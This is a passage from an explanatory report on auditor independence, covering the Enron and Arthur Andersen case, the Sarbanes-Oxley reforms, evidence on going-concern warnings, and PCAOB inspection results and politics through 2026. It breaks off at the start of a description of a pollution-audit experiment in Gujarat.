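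EY was conducting its first audit of the company, so it had not yet given an opinion on the accounts. DeAngelo's theory suggests that an auditor is especially exposed to pressure at this stage because it has not yet recovered its start-up costs, but EY gave up the client anyway.

Super Micro said it disagreed with EY's decision. In December 2024 it announced that the special committee had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board, and that the facts examined in the committee's review did not, in the committee's view, support EY's conclusions. The committee still recommended a new chief financial officer. In February 2025 BDO, the new auditor, gave a clean opinion on the accounts and an adverse opinion on internal control. The company did not have to restate its earlier results.

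The clean opinion does not prove that EY was wrong to leave. EY had objected to relying on the people who prepared the accounts and had not publicly identified an incorrect figure. BDO also had the results of an investigation that was unfinished when EY resigned. A database of auditor changes would show that Super Micro lost one auditor and received a clean opinion from the next, which could easily be mistaken for successful opinion shopping.

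## The case record of Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy company, was the seventh-largest public company in the United States in 2001. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had given clean opinions on its accounts for 1997 through 2000. In November 2001 Enron announced that the accounts for all four years were wrong, and on December 2 it filed for bankruptcy, about nine months after Andersen's last opinion. Some people at Andersen had objected to or worried about Enron's accounting, and investigators later published much of what they had written. These doubts never reached the audit reports, so counts of published opinions cannot include them.

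Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) wrote the main account of the transactions, *Report of Investigation*, as a committee of Enron's own board. Powers and Troubh joined the board only after the scandal broke. Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee during the events and took no part in judging the directors. The investigating committee could not compel anyone to talk. Andersen showed it only some working papers and, according to the committee, made no knowledgeable staff available. CNN/Money (2002) reported that Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, denied that the firm had refused to cooperate and said Enron had stopped trying to include it. The committee's findings on how the deals worked are therefore more reliable than its findings on what Andersen knew.

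### How Chewco kept debt off the balance sheet

Enron wanted to invest heavily without reporting more debt, because it needed a good credit rating to trade energy. It often borrowed through special purpose entities, which are separate companies or partnerships set up for a narrow task. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled it and had contributed at least 3% of its capital. The owner's money had to stay at risk for as long as the arrangement lasted.

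Chewco, a partnership formed in 1997, failed the 3% test. It came about as follows:

1. In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, each put $250 million into a partnership called JEDI. Enron contributed its own shares and CalPERS contributed cash. They controlled JEDI jointly, so Enron kept JEDI's debt off its balance sheet.
2. In 1997 Enron agreed to buy out CalPERS for $383 million. Unless it found a new independent partner, it would have to add JEDI to its accounts.
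3. Enron helped to create Chewco to take over the CalPERS stake. Chewco's manager was Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who reported to Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer.
4. Enron and Kopper looked for outside investors but found none, so Chewco borrowed nearly all the money.

| Source of Chewco's money | Amount | How Enron treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays, guaranteed by Enron | $240 million | Debt |
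| Advance from JEDI | $132 million | Debt |
| Barclays money, passed through two shell companies | $11.4 million | Outside equity |
| Kopper and a friend | $0.1 million | Outside equity |

The last two rows come to about 3% of the total. Barclays wanted to call its $11.4 million a loan and Enron wanted to call it equity, so the lawyers wrote documents that allowed both, which was not unusual at the time. But Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI supplied, so Barclays could not lose that part of its money. Even if the rest of those two rows counted as outside equity, it came to only about $4.9 million, or 1.3% of Chewco's capital.

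Enron should therefore have included both Chewco and JEDI in its accounts from November 1997, but it did so only in the restatement four years later. In the table, the effect on profit also includes LJM1, a smaller partnership that Fastow ran himself and that failed the same test in a 1999 deal. The debt is from Chewco and JEDI alone.

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Reduction as a share of reported income | Debt added |
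|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | 27% | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | 19% | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | 28% | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | 10% | $628 million |

Enron cut its reported earnings by $586 million in total, or about a fifth, when other corrections and the first nine months of 2001 are included, according to CFO's *Subtract Half a Billion* (2001).

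Enron hid investment losses through a different group of entities, the Raptors. It had bought shares in young companies and wanted protection in case the share prices fell. Normally a company pays an outsider to bear such a loss. The Raptors promised to pay Enron, but their assets were mostly Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings Enron reported.

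The arrangement could work on paper only while Enron's share price held up. By March 2001, two Raptors could not cover what they owed, and Enron faced a charge of more than $500 million. Enron avoided the charge by giving the Raptors more than $800 million of contracts to receive Enron stock. Powers and colleagues concluded that the hedges had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion between mid-2000 and September 2001.

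### Where Andersen could have objected

The SEC would not have accepted a qualified or adverse opinion on Enron's accounts, so Andersen's power was to refuse a clean opinion until Enron corrected the accounts. Andersen had several opportunities to do so.

In the earliest case, the 1997 audit, Andersen's auditors proposed corrections that would have cut the year's profit from $105 million to $54 million, and Enron refused to make them. According to a book quoted by Sequence Inc., a forensic accounting firm, David Duncan, the partner in charge, had lost the argument about the accounting but could still decide whether the amount was material. He decided that it was not, and Andersen gave a clean opinion.

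The $51 million was 49% of the profit Enron reported and 94% of the profit it would have reported after the corrections. Berardino later defended the decision to Congress by saying that 1997 had been an unusually poor year, so the auditors had compared the amount with normal earnings. The managers of the garden-tool company made the same argument. Enron had earned $584 million in 1996, and $51 million is just under 9% of that. The SEC staff had not yet published their bulletin on materiality in early 1998, but 9% is well above even the old 5% rule of thumb. Enron did not make the corrections until the 2001 restatement.

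Andersen also reviewed Chewco in 1997, for $80,000. Berardino testified that the firm knew $11.4 million had come from a large financial institution but did not know about the cash security. If so, Andersen missed a reason to object. In the 1999 deal with LJM1, by contrast, Andersen admitted that it misjudged whether the entity passed the test.

By 2000 Andersen knew that Fastow's partnerships were risky. In May it told the board's audit committee that transactions with related parties would get high priority "due to the inherent risks that were present", according to the board's investigation, excerpted in Baird and Picker's *Enron* (2002). Andersen had also agreed to examine Enron's internal controls for that year, although no law yet required it, so it could also have issued an adverse opinion on them. Instead, it reported favorably. The board had ordered close supervision of Fastow's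 deals, but Enron's managers supervised them poorly, and Andersen did not report this to the audit committee.

On February 5, 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. An e-mail written the next day records that they talked about Enron's aggressive accounting, Fastow's conflict of interest and the disclosure of his deals. They also thought Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep Enron and planned to suggest that its board appoint a special committee to check whether the deals were fair to the company.

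A week after the e-mail, Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the related-party disclosures and would give an unqualified opinion. Powers and colleagues found that Andersen never told the committee, which was supposed to supervise Enron's accounts, about its partners' serious reservations. The partners' meeting does not prove that Andersen knew the accounts were false, since accounting firms regularly review risky clients, but the partners were concerned enough to discuss resigning.

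Carl Bass belonged to Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised audit teams on difficult accounting questions. He objected to aspects of several Enron transactions, including how the Raptors' ability to pay was measured. Duncan's team overruled some of his advice. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, complained about Bass, and in March 2001 Andersen stopped Bass from advising on Enron. Enron thus got a critic removed without changing auditors. Studies of auditor dismissals after negative opinions would miss this case because it involved neither a dismissal nor a negative opinion.

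In September 2001, Andersen finally required Enron to correct its accounting for shares it had given the Raptors in return for promissory notes. Enron had counted the notes as an increase in shareholders' equity. A company normally can't do this, because an unpaid promise to buy its shares has not yet brought in any money. Enron's accountants said Andersen had approved the treatment for the March 2001 deal, which Andersen disputed. The correction made up most of a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity that Enron announced in October.

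An early objection from Andersen would have done less damage. Enron was growing in early 1998 and could probably have survived the embarrassment of a correction. By late 2001 its trading partners were losing confidence, and it was bankrupt within a month of announcing the restatement. Each clean opinion also made it harder for Andersen to object later, since doing so would have meant admitting that its earlier opinions were wrong.

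Enron's directors treated Andersen's silence as approval. When managers presented the first Raptor to the finance committee in May 2000, they listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first risk and Andersen's review as one of the safeguards against it. Notes from the meeting record that the deal did not transfer economic risk, which should have alarmed anyone who was told it was a hedge. The directors did not question Andersen about it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) criticizes the directors more strongly than the board's own investigation did, and concludes that they knowingly allowed high-risk accounting. If that is right, better information from Andersen might not have made them act.

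### Fees, consulting and other explanations

Enron paid Andersen $52 million for 2000. Berardino gave Congress a breakdown at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2001. (The transcript puts the total at $59 million, but the parts add up to $52 million.)

| Work | Fee |
|---|---|
| Audit | $25 million |
| Consulting | $13 million |
| Other work, mostly tax and audit-related | $14 million |

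Enron supplied roughly 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year, which was a poor reason for the firm as a whole to risk its reputation. But Enron was far more important to the Houston office, and Duncan's career depended on this client. This resembles the invented example in which the local partners lose less by staying silent. The discussion of $100 million a year also suggests that the partners were thinking about future fees. It is not direct evidence that fees decided the matter, however, and the reason stated in the e-mail for keeping Enron was that Andersen had the right people and procedures to manage the risk.

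Many critics blamed consulting, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) listed it among the main auditing issues raised by Enron. Berardino replied that much of the $27 million in non-audit fees was for work that only an auditor could do, and that consulting was not the fundamental issue because "the reality is that auditors are paid by their clients". He was right about the last point, since Andersen would still have had a $25 million audit fee to lose if Enron had bought all its consulting elsewhere.

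The argument against some of the non-audit work is stronger. Between 1997 and 2001 Andersen billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, including more than $1 million for the Raptors. These fees were a small part of Andersen's income from Enron, but the work meant that Andersen was auditing transactions it had helped to design. An auditor who finds an error in such a transaction has to criticize the firm's own advice. Robert Herdman, the SEC's chief accountant, told the House hearing that he did not think any rule prohibited an accounting firm from auditing an entity it had helped to set up. The Senate subcommittee also faulted Enron's board for letting Andersen do internal audit work, which meant that Andersen checked the company's controls for management and then relied on those controls as the outside auditor.

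Weak internal review explains more of the record than consulting fees do. Bass, a specialist at Andersen, saw problems, but Duncan, the partner who dealt with Enron, could overrule him. If Bass's advice had been binding, Duncan could have told Enron that the decision was not his to make. Andersen had also audited Waste Management and Sunbeam, which had large accounting scandals too, and this suggests that the weakness was not confined to the Enron team. But better review would not have helped with facts that nobody at Andersen knew.

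Berardino blamed Enron for the largest error. He said the company had not given Andersen important information about Chewco, which he said accounted for 80% of the part of the restatement that concerned special purpose entities. Some evidence supports him. A letter of December 30, 1997, signed by Kopper and an Enron officer, set out the $6.6 million of cash security, and Ben Glisan, who handled the accounting for the deal, had attended meetings about it. Powers and colleagues thought it implausible that Glisan believed Chewco passed the test if he knew of the security. Kopper also had money at stake, since he and his friend had invested $125,000 and received more than $10 million when Enron bought Chewco out in 2001.

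Yet other Enron employees said people had discussed the cash security openly, and Andersen's papers mention the $16.6 million payment from JEDI that supplied it. An auditor who traced that payment to the bank might have found the problem. Berardino told the House hearing that he did not know whether Enron had withheld the information deliberately. Deception about Chewco also cannot explain the waived 1997 corrections, the misjudgment of LJM1 or the treatment of Bass, because Andersen had the relevant facts in all three cases.

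The accounting rules made all of this easier. The 3% test came from rules written around 1990, originally for leasing deals, and it let a company keep an entity off its balance sheet while retaining nearly all of the entity's risks and rewards. Berardino said Andersen had argued for a test based on who bore the risks, but had lost that debate within the profession. A fixed percentage encourages companies to design deals that just pass, and gives an auditor who dislikes the result little ground for refusing it. The rules were not entirely rigid, though, since the SEC staff regarded 3% as a minimum that might be too low in some cases. More importantly, Enron had to restate its accounts because Chewco and LJM1 failed even this lenient test.

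These explanations overlap, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from a single case. A partner who wants to keep a client may ask fewer questions, which makes it easier for the client to deceive him. Separating the two would require a comparison with other clients, such as those that paid Andersen as much but had simpler accounts, or those of a firm whose specialists could overrule the partner in charge.

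The Enron case shows that doubts at a senior level and a specialist's written objections are not always enough to prevent a clean opinion. It is weak evidence of how often auditors give in. Investigators examined Enron closely because it failed, and nobody has published the e-mails from audits in which a partner refused a large client and the client corrected its accounts. A single case also doesn't refute Reynolds and Francis's evidence, averaged across many companies, that local offices did not favor their most important clients.

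### The shredding and the Supreme Court

On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million in a press release that described the charges behind the loss as "non-recurring". Duncan had warned Enron that the description might mislead investors, and he recorded the warning in a memo. Nancy Temple, a lawyer at Andersen, suggested removing her name from the memo, along with wording that implied Andersen had found the release misleading. A spokesman said Temple wanted her conversations with Duncan left out because they were legally privileged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Memo Cites Objections*.

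The SEC wrote to Enron the next day asking for information. On October 23, Duncan told the Enron audit team to follow Andersen's document policy, which called for destroying drafts and other papers not needed to support the audit. The staff then shredded large amounts of paper and deleted e-mails. SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* notes that the firm gave such orders knowing an SEC investigation was imminent. Andersen did not tell its employees to preserve Enron documents until November 9, after it received a subpoena.

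In March 2002 the Justice Department charged Andersen with obstruction of justice, alleging that it had "corruptly" persuaded its employees to destroy documents to keep them from an official proceeding. Duncan pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution, and in June a jury convicted the firm. The NACDL, a group of defense lawyers that supported Andersen's appeal, argued that the entire conviction depended on Temple's edits to the one memo, which recorded a rare objection by Andersen to something Enron was doing (*Arthur Andersen, LLP v. United States*).

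Many clients had already left Andersen after the indictment, and the firm, which had about 85,000 employees worldwide, stopped auditing US public companies by the end of August 2002. It had kept Enron, a client worth $52 million a year, but lost a business worth $9 billion. Other accounting firms could now see that staying silent about a client's problems might destroy them, although the immediate cause of Andersen's collapse was a prosecution for destroying documents, not a judgment about its audit opinions.

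The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction on May 31, 2005, in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The law punishes only people who "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade others to withhold or destroy documents, because such persuasion can be legitimate. Companies routinely discard old files, and a lawyer may properly advise a client not to hand over privileged papers. The trial judge had told the jury that an intent to "subvert, undermine, or impede" an official proceeding's fact-finding was enough, according to *Significant Meaninglessness*. Under that instruction, jurors could convict Andersen even if its staff honestly believed they were acting lawfully.

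The justices held that the instructions "failed to convey the requisite consciousness of wrongdoing", as quoted in eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen’s Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005). They also held that prosecutors had to connect the destruction to a particular proceeding that Andersen had at least foreseen.

The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without finding Andersen innocent or deciding whether a properly instructed jury could have convicted the firm on the same evidence. Prosecutors chose not to hold a second trial, and Duncan later withdrew his guilty plea. Because the charge concerned only the documents, neither the jury nor the justices had to decide whether Andersen should have given Enron a clean opinion.

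## Independence rules since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and before-and-after evidence

Congress responded to the accounting scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on July 30, 2002. Companies still pay their auditors under the act, but managers lost several ways of using those payments to pressure auditors. Going-concern warnings became much more common at about the same time. But most of the new rules took effect after the sharpest rise, so narrower comparisons provide better evidence on whether the rules worked.

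### How the act limits a client's leverage

The act reduces what an auditor can lose by reporting bad news and makes it riskier to stay silent.

The ban on consulting reduces the income an auditor risks losing by displeasing a client. An accounting firm may no longer sell an audit client bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing, the design of accounting systems or several other services. Before the ban, managers could punish an auditor by cancelling a consulting contract, which attracts much less attention than dismissing the auditor. The ban also stops firms from auditing some of their own work, and would have kept Andersen from doing internal audit work for Enron. Firms can still sell tax advice to audit clients if the audit committee approves it in advance.

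The act also makes it harder for managers to dismiss an auditor. At a listed company, the audit committee now chooses the auditor, sets the fee and settles disagreements between the auditor and management. Its members may not accept consulting fees from the company. If the furniture chain's finance chief wants to replace an auditor who insists on adding $40 million of leases, the decision belongs to directors who do not report to management. Carcello and Neal found that independent committees protected auditors from dismissal, which suggests that giving them this authority can help. But managers deal with the auditor all year, and a committee that meets a few times a year may rely heavily on the managers' opinion of the auditor's work.

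The partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews it must both rotate off after five years, which limits how long either can depend on one client. Rotation also gives partners a reason to be careful, because their successors may question decisions they accepted. But the firm keeps the client, so the new partner has the same fee to protect.

Some auditors hope for a job with a client. Under the act, a firm cannot audit a company if its chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked on the company's audit for the firm within the previous year. The waiting period also reduces the risk that auditors will trust a recent colleague too readily, or that the colleague will know exactly how they test the accounts. But an auditor can still move after a year, or take a more junior job sooner.

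PCAOB inspections make it riskier for auditors to stay silent about a client's problems. Inspectors make annual visits to firms with more than 100 public clients and visit other firms at least once every three years. Before 2002, accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. Investors rarely sue unless they have lost money, but inspectors can find an unsupported opinion even if the company never fails. Public companies fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees, so a company cannot stop paying because it dislikes what inspectors find.

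Audits of internal control also make it harder for auditors to stay silent about problems, because an auditor may have to report a material weakness even after the company has corrected its accounts.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the company still pays for its audit, and its audit committee decides how much the auditor receives. The act did not require companies to change accounting firms. Section 207 only ordered a study of mandatory rotation. The General Accounting Office carried out the study and concluded in 2003 that mandatory rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen auditor independence. KPMG could therefore remain Silicon Valley Bank's auditor for 28 years.

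### Why warnings rose between 2000 and 2002

Auditors gave going-concern opinions to 9.82% of companies in 2000 and 16.57% in 2002, an increase of more than two-thirds. Carson and colleagues found an average rate of 15.9% for 2000 to 2010, so the rate did not simply fall back after 2002.

The timing rules out most of the act's provisions as an explanation. Auditors usually sign their reports early in the following year, so most reports for 2001 appeared before the act existed. When most reports for 2002 appeared, the SEC had only just adopted its detailed rules on consulting and audit committees, in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*. The PCAOB had not yet inspected any firms, and compulsory audits of internal control were more than a year away. However, auditors knew that stricter rules were coming and may have changed their behavior early.

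The economy was also much worse. A recession began in March 2001, and many young companies that had survived by selling shares could no longer find buyers. More companies therefore deserved a warning, even if auditors' standards stayed the same.

Auditors also had more reason to fear lawsuits and prosecution, because Andersen had lost its business within months of its indictment and Congress was investigating the profession. Andersen's collapse also forced its clients to find new auditors, who had no earlier clean opinions to defend and may have been more cautious about companies they did not know.

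Researchers can partly separate the effect of more cautious auditors from that of a weaker economy by looking only at companies that went bankrupt. A recession causes more bankruptcies, but it does not necessarily lead auditors to warn about a larger share of the companies that are about to fail. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama found in 2005 that auditors warned about a larger share after December 2001, when Enron filed for bankruptcy, than in the two years before. This suggests auditors became more cautious, but the change began before the act.

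Feldmann and Read tracked the same pattern through 2008 and reported in 2010 that the increase had faded, roughly to the earlier level. The act was still in force, so a temporary scare explains the rise and fall better than the rules do. But the companies that failed in 2008 may have been harder to identify in advance, because credit became scarce so suddenly.

The act may also have changed which firms audited public companies. DeFond and Lennox reported in 2011 that more than 600 small accounting firms stopped doing so between 2001 and 2008. The firms that took over their clients were more likely to give going-concern opinions. Warnings among those clients could therefore increase without any auditor becoming more willing to give them, because weaker firms left when they faced registration and inspection.

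### Fee dependence and inspection

In 2009, Chan Li tested whether the link between fees and warnings had changed. Li measured each client's share of a local audit office's income and checked whether the office warned its most important clients less often. Li found no significant link in 2001. In 2003, offices were more likely to warn clients that supplied a larger share of their fees.

This is the opposite of what critics of client payment would expect, and it resembles Reynolds and Francis's result for 1996. But Li compared only two years, and 2003, soon after Andersen's collapse, was exceptional, so the study does not show that the change lasted. As in the earlier studies, the effect of fees is hard to separate from the effect of a client's financial condition.

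Phillip Lamoreaux's 2016 study provides the best evidence that inspections affect what auditors report. Auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States must register with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, did not let PCAOB inspectors examine them. Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses.

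Both groups audited companies subject to US securities law, and clients chose and paid the auditors in both. The comparison therefore suggests that outside inspection can make client-paid auditors more willing to report bad news. Inspections weren't randomly assigned, however, and countries that refused them may have differed in other ways that changed over the same period. The increase in going-concern warnings could also mean that auditors were just adding needless ones, but the increase in reported control weaknesses makes that less likely.

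### Changing the partner or the firm

Studies of partner rotation in the United States have found small effects. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used PCAOB data and found no evidence that audits got worse as partners approached the five-year limit, and little evidence that they improved when a new partner took over. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) found that rotation did not change how often accounts contained misstatements, but companies discovered and announced more past errors after a new partner arrived, so new partners may be better at finding old mistakes than at preventing new ones.

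Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found a clearer benefit from partner rotation in China. They had data on the corrections auditors obtained before companies published their accounts, which American researchers usually cannot see. Auditors obtained more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year, an effect that studies of published opinions would have missed. The departing partner presumably expected the successor to check the work.

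Changing the whole firm should affect incentives more strongly. An auditor who must leave next year has no future profit from the client to protect. The next firm will also examine the accounts, and it has no reason to defend a competitor's decisions. Opponents reply that a new firm knows less about the company and is more likely to miss errors. It also has to recover its start-up costs, which is a source of pressure in DeAngelo's theory. The PCAOB asked for comments on the idea in 2011 and later dropped it, but the European Union has required rotation since 2016, generally after ten years.

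Evidence from countries that tried mandatory audit-firm rotation earlier is mostly unfavorable. Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009) compared Spanish audits of distressed companies in 1991–94, when the law limited how long a firm could audit a client, with audits in 1995–2000, after Spain had repealed the limit. They found no evidence that the limit had made auditors more likely to give a going-concern warning. But this is a weak test, because Spain had introduced the nine-year limit only in 1988, so most companies had not reached it before the repeal.

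Italy had a nine-year limit on audit firm tenure for much longer. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that Italian companies' reported earnings were less reliable in the first three years after a forced change of firm than in later years. Losing the old auditor's knowledge therefore seems to be a real drawback of rotation. The study does not show how often a long-serving auditor keeps quiet to retain a client, which is the problem rotation is supposed to solve.

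### What inspectors find behind clean opinions

PCAOB inspectors review auditors' working papers, which are closed to researchers and investors. Part I.A, the most serious part of their reports, lists an audit as deficient if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives these deficiency rates for the six largest US firms, with the Big Four listed first.

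| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The 2025 rates cover 64 audits at each Big Four firm, 29 at BDO and 27 at Grant Thornton. Inspectors select most audits because they consider the accounts risky or difficult to audit, and then concentrate on the hardest parts. The sample is therefore not representative, and the rates do not show that 8% of all Big Four audits, or a third of all BDO audits, are deficient.

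The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C.* (2026) has enough detail to show how much choosing risky audits might raise the deficiency rate. Inspectors reviewed 88 BDO audits over the three years. They chose 66 for their risk and found 44 of those deficient, or 67%. They chose most of the other 22 at random and found nine of them deficient, or 41%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the selection of risky audits explains only part of BDO's high rate.

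A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. The auditor may have skipped a test that the company would have passed. Inspectors often cannot tell, because they see the auditor's papers and the company's public filings but not its books. Over the three years, they found 53 deficient BDO audits. In four of these, the company corrected its accounts, BDO changed its opinion on internal control to adverse, or both. Some of the other 49 clients may still have had inaccurate accounts, since nobody repeated their audits in full.

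One of the deficient audits in 2025 concerned a going-concern decision. The company had shown signs that it might not survive, but BDO concluded that management's plans removed the doubt. BDO relied on management's forecasts and, according to the PCAOB, did not evaluate them beyond learning how the company had prepared them. The hearing-aid company's auditor would make the same mistake if it accepted a forecast of rising sales without checking it. The PCAOB identifies the company only as "Issuer D", so its shareholders cannot tell that the auditor lacked support for leaving out a warning.

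Other findings concern rules meant to protect independence. In four instances at three companies, BDO provided services without the audit committee's advance approval. In nine of the 29 audits, it failed to tell the committee things the committee was entitled to know, such as how it had assessed the company's ability to survive or which misstatements it had found. These omissions matter because a committee can't support the auditor in a dispute it hasn't heard about. In two audits, BDO's published description of a critical audit matter included procedures it had not performed.

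Four of the ten deficient audits in 2025 were BDO's first audit of that company. This fits the concern that newly appointed auditors know too little about the company, but it is weak evidence unless we know how many of the other 19 audits were also first audits.

Inspectors' findings are strong evidence that auditors often sign clean opinions without enough support, but weaker evidence that fees are the reason. An auditor may skip a test to please the client, to save time, or because nobody on the team understood the accounting. The first two motives can be hard to separate, since finishing on time and within budget also pleases the client.

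The improvement since 2023 is probably at least partly real, because it appears at all six firms. EY attributes its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the PCAOB warns that the audits it selects for inspection vary from year to year, so the results are not necessarily comparable over time or between firms. Firms may also have become better at documenting their work. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, argues that inspectors focus too much on documentation, and points out that deficiency rates had risen even as companies restated their accounts less often. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) summarizes her criticism.

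The global figures are less encouraging. A survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions, including the United States, found deficiencies in 292 of 836 inspected audits (35%) by members of the six largest international networks in 2025, according to Ho's *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey* (2026). The rate had fallen from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 before rising again, and the networks have agreed to aim for 24% by the end of 2027. These regulators also select audits by risk.

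### Attempts to shrink the PCAOB

The PCAOB came close to abolition in 2025. On May 22 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have transferred the board's duties to the SEC. The Senate was considering the bill under a procedure that lets budget measures pass by a simple majority. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, its adviser on procedure, ruled that abolishing the PCAOB was a policy change and would need 60 votes (Journal of Accountancy, *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*). The Senate then removed the provision.

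The SEC changed the board's leadership instead, since it appoints the members. Ho's *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner at EY, one of the largest audit firms. Logothetis understands how audits work, but he now leads the body that inspects his former firm. Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the PCAOB has since approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, compared with nearly $400 million for 2025. The SEC still has to approve it. Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reported in August that the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

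The new board is also reconsidering part of QC 1000, a standard on firms' internal quality control that is due to take effect on December 15, 2026. The version adopted in 2024 required firms with more than 100 public clients to include outsiders in their oversight of audit quality. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping that requirement because it had proved costlier and more difficult than expected. Andersen's specialists could not stop Duncan, so the quality of internal review matters, but an outsider overseeing the whole system would not necessarily hear about a dispute over one client.

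Future inspections will focus more on these quality-control systems. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said this might be tougher on firms, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders*. A good system could prevent many deficient audits. But if inspectors examine fewer individual audits as a result, they will have fewer chances to discover that a clean opinion lacked support.

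The public will also learn less about which audits went wrong. In July 2026, PCAOB staff decided that settled disciplinary orders should generally not name the client unless, for instance, the company has already admitted relevant problems or another regulator is taking public action. This protects companies that may have done nothing wrong, but it also makes it harder for investors to reconsider a clean opinion they relied on.

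Christina Ho still wants Congress to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC. She argues that the board's power to fund itself by charging companies has weakened control over its spending. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked for stronger inspections and enforcement instead, according to Gibson Dunn. Inspections could continue after a transfer to the SEC, but Congress could then cut their funding through the SEC's annual budget.

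### The SEC's proposals on control audits and independence

The SEC's May 2026 proposal on internal control would affect published negative opinions more directly. Only companies that have at least $2 billion in publicly held shares and have filed reports for at least five years would still need an auditor's opinion on their controls. The new definition of large accelerated filers would cover 19.2% of public companies, down from 35.4% now, according to Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* (2026).

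Business groups say these audits cost more than they are worth and discourage companies from selling shares to the public. Investor advocates answer that companies stay private because they can now raise plenty of money without public markets. Exempt companies would still have to assess their own controls and report weaknesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). Managers at smaller companies already report many weaknesses themselves, so investors would keep some of this information but lose an outside check on managers who report none.

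The five-year wait would apply even to very large new companies. Ro Sokhi, a partner at the professional services firm UHY, said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could benefit if they went public. Under current rules, they would generally need an auditor's opinion on their controls by their second annual report.

The SEC is also reviewing its independence rules, but its chief accountant, Hohl, denies that it wants to weaken them. The SEC last revised the rules substantially in 2020, focusing them more on relationships likely to affect an auditor's judgment. One of its examples was a partner still repaying student loans taken out before joining the firm. According to Ho's *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026), the staff plan to update their published FAQs and work with the PCAOB on standards it adopted temporarily more than twenty years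 ago. They are also studying private equity investment in accounting firms, which can pay for new technology but gives outside owners a financial interest in the firm's profits.

Hohl has also heard complaints that the rules leave some companies with no choice of auditor. A large multinational may need one of the Big Four. If it buys prohibited services from three of them, only the fourth can audit it, so the audit committee cannot credibly threaten to replace a poor auditor. Looser rules would give the committee more candidates, but they would let an auditor earn more from services that management could cancel after an unwelcome opinion. Under the existing rules, the company could instead keep a second firm eligible by buying its consulting elsewhere.

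## Experiments and reforms that changed who selects or pays the auditor

Studies of fees and warnings compare auditors who all depend on their clients for income, so they cannot show how the same auditors would behave if someone else hired or paid them. A few experiments and reforms have changed that arrangement. The best experiment concerns pollution audits, where researchers can check an auditor's figures by measuring the pollution again.

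### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) is based on work with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator.

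Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported, even though the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly $800. Plants paid about $480 on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300.

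The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

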